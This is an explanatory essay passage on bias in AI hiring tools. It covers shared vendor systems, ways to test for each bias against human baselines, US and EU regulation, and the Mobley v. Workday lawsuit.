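The philosophers Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman argue in *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2022) that an arbitrary decision by one employer is not usually a serious wrong in itself. It becomes one when the same arbitrary rule, repeated across employers, shuts a person out of a large part of the job market.

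In the example, shared software would have to shortlist 90% of capable southerners for them to do as well as they would with four independent recruiters. With two hospitals, it would have to shortlist 69%. The required accuracy rises with the number of employers, so matching a single recruiter isn't enough.

This calculation exaggerates the difference, though. Recruiters share stereotypes, so their errors are not independent, and employers that buy the same product may set it up differently. More than 11,500 organisations use software from Workday, which is defending a lawsuit over its screening features, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). But the company says that two firms built the three disputed features and trained them on different data, and that each customer decides whether to switch them on and how to configure them. It is also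 unclear how much of the repeated rejection at pymetrics' clients came from sharing a vendor.

Corrections to a shared system also reach every employer that uses it. If the vendor drops the irrelevant certificate, all four hospitals benefit at once, whereas four recruiters would each have to change their habits separately. So there is a stronger case for extra testing of widely used software than for banning any system that makes a given number of mistakes. Employers can also make it less likely that they all repeat the same mistake, for example by choosing their own criteria or having a person look again at applicants just below the cut-off.

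### One standard for people and machines

In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019), John Zerilli, Alistair Knott and colleagues argue that regulators may apply a double standard to algorithms, demanding more transparency from software than any person can provide, because they overestimate how well people can explain themselves. A manager justifies a decision by mentioning her goals and beliefs, not her neurons. Zerilli and colleagues think software should likewise give the kind of reasons people give each other, and that it usually doesn't need to explain its internal workings.

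Research on hiring gives reason to doubt people's explanations of their decisions. In the police chief experiment, evaluators gave job-related reasons for a choice that depended on the applicant's sex. People also see more bias in ratings when they think an algorithm produced them, which could lead the public to demand more of software without good reason.

But a plausible reason for a hiring decision is weak evidence that the decision was unbiased, whether it comes from a manager or from software. Employers accept such reasons from managers because they rarely have anything better, whereas they often can get better evidence about software. It makes sense to hold both to the same limit on bias and still test software more thoroughly, because it can be tested that way.

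*Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2018), by Jon Kleinberg, Jens Ludwig, Sendhil Mullainathan and Cass Sunstein, uses this advantage to argue for algorithms. When a manager rejects someone, a court has to guess at his motives, and he may not know them himself. The designers of an algorithm have to choose the outcome it predicts, the data it learns from and the facts it considers about each candidate. An investigator can examine these choices and find out what the algorithm would have done if the applicant had been different.

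Suppose a southern name lowers the callback rate from 25% to 23%. A researcher who tests recruiters with fictitious applications needs about 3,500 under each name before a gap of this size becomes statistically significant. With software, she can submit the same 1,000 files under both names. If the southern name turns 30 callbacks into rejections and 10 rejections into callbacks, the rate falls by the same two points, and the standard test for paired results gives:

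z = (30 − 10) ÷ √(30 + 10) ≈ 3.2

The result is clearly significant with far fewer files, because the researcher compares each one with itself.

Kleinberg and colleagues add the condition that regulation must make companies keep the necessary records and let investigators see them. Without that access, software can be harder to investigate than a manager, whom a lawyer can question under oath. Even litigants may not get the data they need. Workday says the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data they obtained from the company contained no ages.

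American and European policy on demographic data is moving in opposite directions. In July 2026, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law against job discrimination, voted 2–1 to propose ending a reporting requirement that dates from 1966. Companies with at least 100 employees must report the sex, race and ethnicity of their workers in ten job categories, according to Greene's *Trump Administration Moves to Stop Collecting Demographic Data on U.S. Workers* (2026). The agency said the data were unnecessary for enforcing the law and a substantial burden to collect. A lawyer quoted in Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* said such data can help employers defend themselves as well as help workers sue. The reports cover employees, not applicants, so they cannot show directly how a screening system treats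 people, but they can suggest where to look. The European Union has instead widened the legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias in certain cases, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

### Whether selection predicts performance

Personnel psychologists have long judged a selection method by how well it predicts job performance. In 2023 their professional society, SIOP, said that AI-based assessments should do so accurately and produce consistent scores. This standard is appealing because it applies equally to an interview, a diploma requirement and a language model, so nobody needs to decide whether a machine deserves more suspicion than a person.

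It would expose some weaknesses that a comparison with recruiters could miss. For instance, the pymetrics models learned to recognise people like a client's current employees, who may not all be good at their jobs. Such a model might predict performance, but someone has to check whether it does.

The check requires more data than many employers have. To have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.3 between scores and performance, an employer needs ratings for about 85 recruits. A hospital that hires one purchasing coordinator every few years will never have that many, so it must rely on evidence from other employers, whose jobs and applicants may differ. Supervisors' ratings may also be biased, and software that predicts biased ratings well will reproduce the supervisors' prejudices.

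Accuracy can also conflict with fair treatment of individuals, as it did in *Manhart*. A hiring system that used an applicant's sex might make slightly more accurate predictions but still fail the irrelevant-fact test. Predictive accuracy is a good reason to use a system, but an employer also needs to limit how the system achieves it.

### A fair test for each bias

No single test covers all the biases in hiring, and for some of them there is no human result to compare with.

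| Bias | Fair test of a system | Human baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Stereotyping by name | Change only the name and see whether the score changes | Exists for many groups and jobs, from correspondence experiments |
| Contrast with the previous candidate | Shuffle the order of candidates | Exists for two organisations, where a strong predecessor cost a candidate about 6 and 13 points |
| Bandwagon effect | Add a colleague's opinion, favourable or unfavourable at random | Only laboratory results and a software company's records |
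| Giving reasons that aren't the real causes | Change the fact that the reason mentions, then the name, and compare the effects | Only group results from laboratories |
| Preference for a model's own writing | Submit the same content as written by a person and by the model | None makes sense |
| Rejection by every employer that shares a system | Follow the same applicants across employers | Makes sense only for a whole job market, not for one recruiter |

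A candidate's name should have no effect on an automated hiring decision, however much it affects human recruiters, because no employer needs to discriminate by name even slightly. Employers testing for this bias should also vary the wording and details that go with a name, because several language models reacted more to typically masculine wording than to the name itself.

The order test matters mainly for a system that compares candidates with each other or retains earlier files while assessing later ones. The employer should rerun the ranking with the candidates in several random orders and see who moves on or off the shortlist.

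Testing how a system responds to a colleague's opinion needs more care, because the colleague may know something useful. If a comment says that the candidate solved a difficult supply problem in her last job, the score should rise. The employer could compare the effect of that comment with the effect of "everyone loved her", which offers no evidence. A system that reacts as strongly to the second comment is following the majority. No published experiment has run this test on real hiring committees, so an employer that wanted a human baseline would have to run it on its own staff.

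An employer can check the software's stated reasons against the actual causes of its decisions by changing an applicant's file and scoring it again. Suppose the software rejects a southerner and lists her lack of budget experience as the reason. The employer adds a year of that experience to her file, and her score rises by one point. The employer then restores the original file and gives her a northern name, and the score rises by four points. The stated reason was true but left out the more important cause. A recruiter would remember the file, so researchers can run this test on people only by showing different versions to different groups, as in the police chief experiment.

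Comparing models with recruiters on preference for their own writing makes no sense, because recruiters don't write applicants' résumés. Comparing a model's rating of its own bias with people's ratings of theirs would be equally pointless, because neither measures the effect of bias on decisions.

### What the law requires

As of December 2026, none of the main US or EU rules on automated hiring requires a system to perform at least as well as human evaluators.

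| Rule | Status | Standard it comes closest to | Comparison with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title VII (United States) | In force, but federal agencies are retreating from adverse-impact cases | Same for people and machines, with a defence for job-related practices | Possible, if an applicant proposes human judgement as an alternative |
| New York City's Local Law 144 | In force | Stricter for software | None |
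| California's regulations | In force since October 2025 | Same for both | None |
| Illinois's amended Human Rights Act | In force since January 2026 | Same for both, plus notice | None |
| Colorado's SB 26-189 | Applies from 1 January 2027 | Stricter for software, mainly in procedure | None |
| EU AI Act | Hiring duties apply from 2 December 2027 | Stricter for software | None |

**Federal law.** Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to discriminate by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin, and separate statutes cover age and disability. Title VII applies to a recruiter and a computer program alike. It also covers adverse impact, which lawyers usually call disparate impact. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) sets out the three steps of such a case:

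1. The applicant shows that a particular practice causes the disparity.
2. The employer shows that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity.
3. The applicant can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective practice with less adverse impact.

Only the last step in these rules could involve a comparison with human evaluators. An applicant might argue that structured interviews or different software would work as well as the employer's software and exclude fewer people. The comparison is with the best available alternative, so an employer can't win simply by showing that its old recruiters were worse.

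In 1978 the EEOC and three other agencies adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, the source of the four-fifths rule. The guidelines treat a selection procedure with an adverse impact as discriminatory unless the employer has validated it, for example by showing that it predicts job performance. They also count casual interviews as selection procedures, so in principle employers must provide the same evidence for human judgments as for automated ones.

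The Office of Legal Counsel concluded on 9 June 2026 that the guidelines are unlawful. In its view, an employer only has to show that a practice is "rational, convenient, or helpful" for a valid business purpose, and courts should presume that common requirements are related to the job. It argues that almost every job requirement affects some group more than another, so liability for unequal outcomes alone pushes employers to make decisions by race. It cites the fire department of New Haven, Connecticut, which had to choose between using a promotion exam on which white firefighters had done better and discarding the results because of race. By this reasoning, a vendor that adjusts a model to raise one group's selection rate might be discriminating.

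Under this reading, validation would no longer be the test. An employer could defend its software with a plausible explanation of why the scores matter, even if nobody had checked whether they predict anything. Duke Power offered a similar defense of its diploma rule, and the Supreme Court rejected it.

The opinion binds neither courts nor private litigants. Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) advises employers that they can still be liable for disparate impact under Title VII. The EEOC, however, has decided to stop investigations based on disparate impact, according to Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact*. The agency's only Democratic appointee, Kalpana Kotagal, criticised the decision, pointing to the growing use of AI tools that can contain biases. OPM, the federal government's personnel office, has removed references to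 the guidelines from its regulations. The EEOC has asked the White House to review a proposal to withdraw the guidelines, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. An applicant who suspects an automated system of adverse impact can still sue, but shouldn't expect the EEOC to investigate on those grounds.

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, applies to software that substantially assists or replaces an employer's judgement. An independent auditor must have examined the software within the past year, and the employer must publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates. The auditor calculates impact ratios by sex and by race or ethnicity, but not by age or disability. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a poor result and still comply. Under certain conditions, employers can also rely on data pooled from several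 companies, which can hide an adverse impact in particular jobs.

Recruiters who use no software need no audit, however biased they are. This is a double standard, though a mild one in practice because the city seems to enforce the audit rule weakly. *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) gives the maximum penalty as $1,500 per violation per day. But when the state comptroller reviewed 32 companies that the city had already checked, the auditors found at least 17 possible violations, compared with the city's one.

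**Other states.** California's regulators hold that existing discrimination law applies fully to automated decisions (PYMNTS, *California Tightens Scrutiny of AI Hiring Tools Amid Reports of Racial Bias*, 2026). Under state regulations, courts may consider whether an employer tested its system for bias, how well and how recently it did so, and what it did about the results. Employers must keep the system's data for four years. Illinois forbids employers to use AI that has a discriminatory effect or to use postcodes as a stand-in for a protected group. It also requires them to tell workers and applicants when they use AI in employment decisions.

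Colorado passed a more ambitious law in 2024 and replaced it before it took effect. DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) notes that the new version drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, employers must tell applicants that they use a covered system and, within 30 days of a rejection, explain what part it played. Applicants can correct wrong data and ask for a human review, "to the extent commercially reasonable". Developers and employers must keep relevant records for at least three years, which partly meets the condition Kleinberg and colleagues set. Only the attorney general can enforce these duties. A legal challenge by the AI company x.AI could delay the law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

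The reviewer in Colorado must be trained, consider the underlying evidence and not simply default to the system's output. That may be hard, since participants in the experiment with biased recommendations copied moderate bias almost exactly. The act also relies on the reviewer to correct the software's errors without adding new ones, but requires no evidence of the reviewer's own accuracy. It explicitly rules out the use of automated technology as a defence to a discrimination claim. Mills reports that Connecticut has had a similar rule since October 2026.

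The EU AI Act of 2024 classes software that filters applications or evaluates candidates as high-risk. Its makers will have to check their data for possible bias, keep technical records, make the software appropriately accurate and allow human oversight. Employers will have to monitor the software and tell candidates that they use it. The Act does not set the required accuracy by comparison with human recruiters, and it places no such duties on recruiters who work without the software.

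These obligations were due to start on 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act shortly before that date, and Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives 2 December 2027 as the new starting date for employment systems. Ordinary European discrimination law applies in the meantime.

### Mobley v. Workday

The most closely watched American case concerns who is responsible when software screens applicants for many employers. Derek Mobley, a Black job seeker, sued Workday in 2023. *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* (Dunham, 2026) reports that Mobley says he was turned down for more than 100 positions at companies using Workday's software, and alleges discrimination by race, age and disability. The judge, Rita Lin, has ruled that Workday can count as an employer under federal discrimination law because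 it does screening that its clients would otherwise do themselves. The ruling doesn't release those clients from liability. In June 2026 Lin also allowed claims under California law to proceed, according to Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit*.

In May 2025 the court provisionally let people with similar age claims join the case, and more than 15,000 have done so. On 10 November 2026 Workday asked the judge to end that arrangement. It also opposed the plaintiffs' request to represent much larger groups, which it says would include millions of applicants. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, Workday argues that its customers' recruiters decided whom to reject and that there is no evidence its AI features scored or screened most of the 15,000.

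Workday also makes an argument that resembles a comparison with a human baseline. Applicants reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that had not. But most applicants for most jobs are rejected or hear nothing, so this similarity is weak evidence about the feature's effect. A useful comparison would need to measure how often older and younger applicants advanced at both sets of employers, and adjust for other differences between the employers.

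The judge will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. She will then have to decide whether the applicants can pursue their claims as a group, which is a separate question from whether the software discriminated against them.
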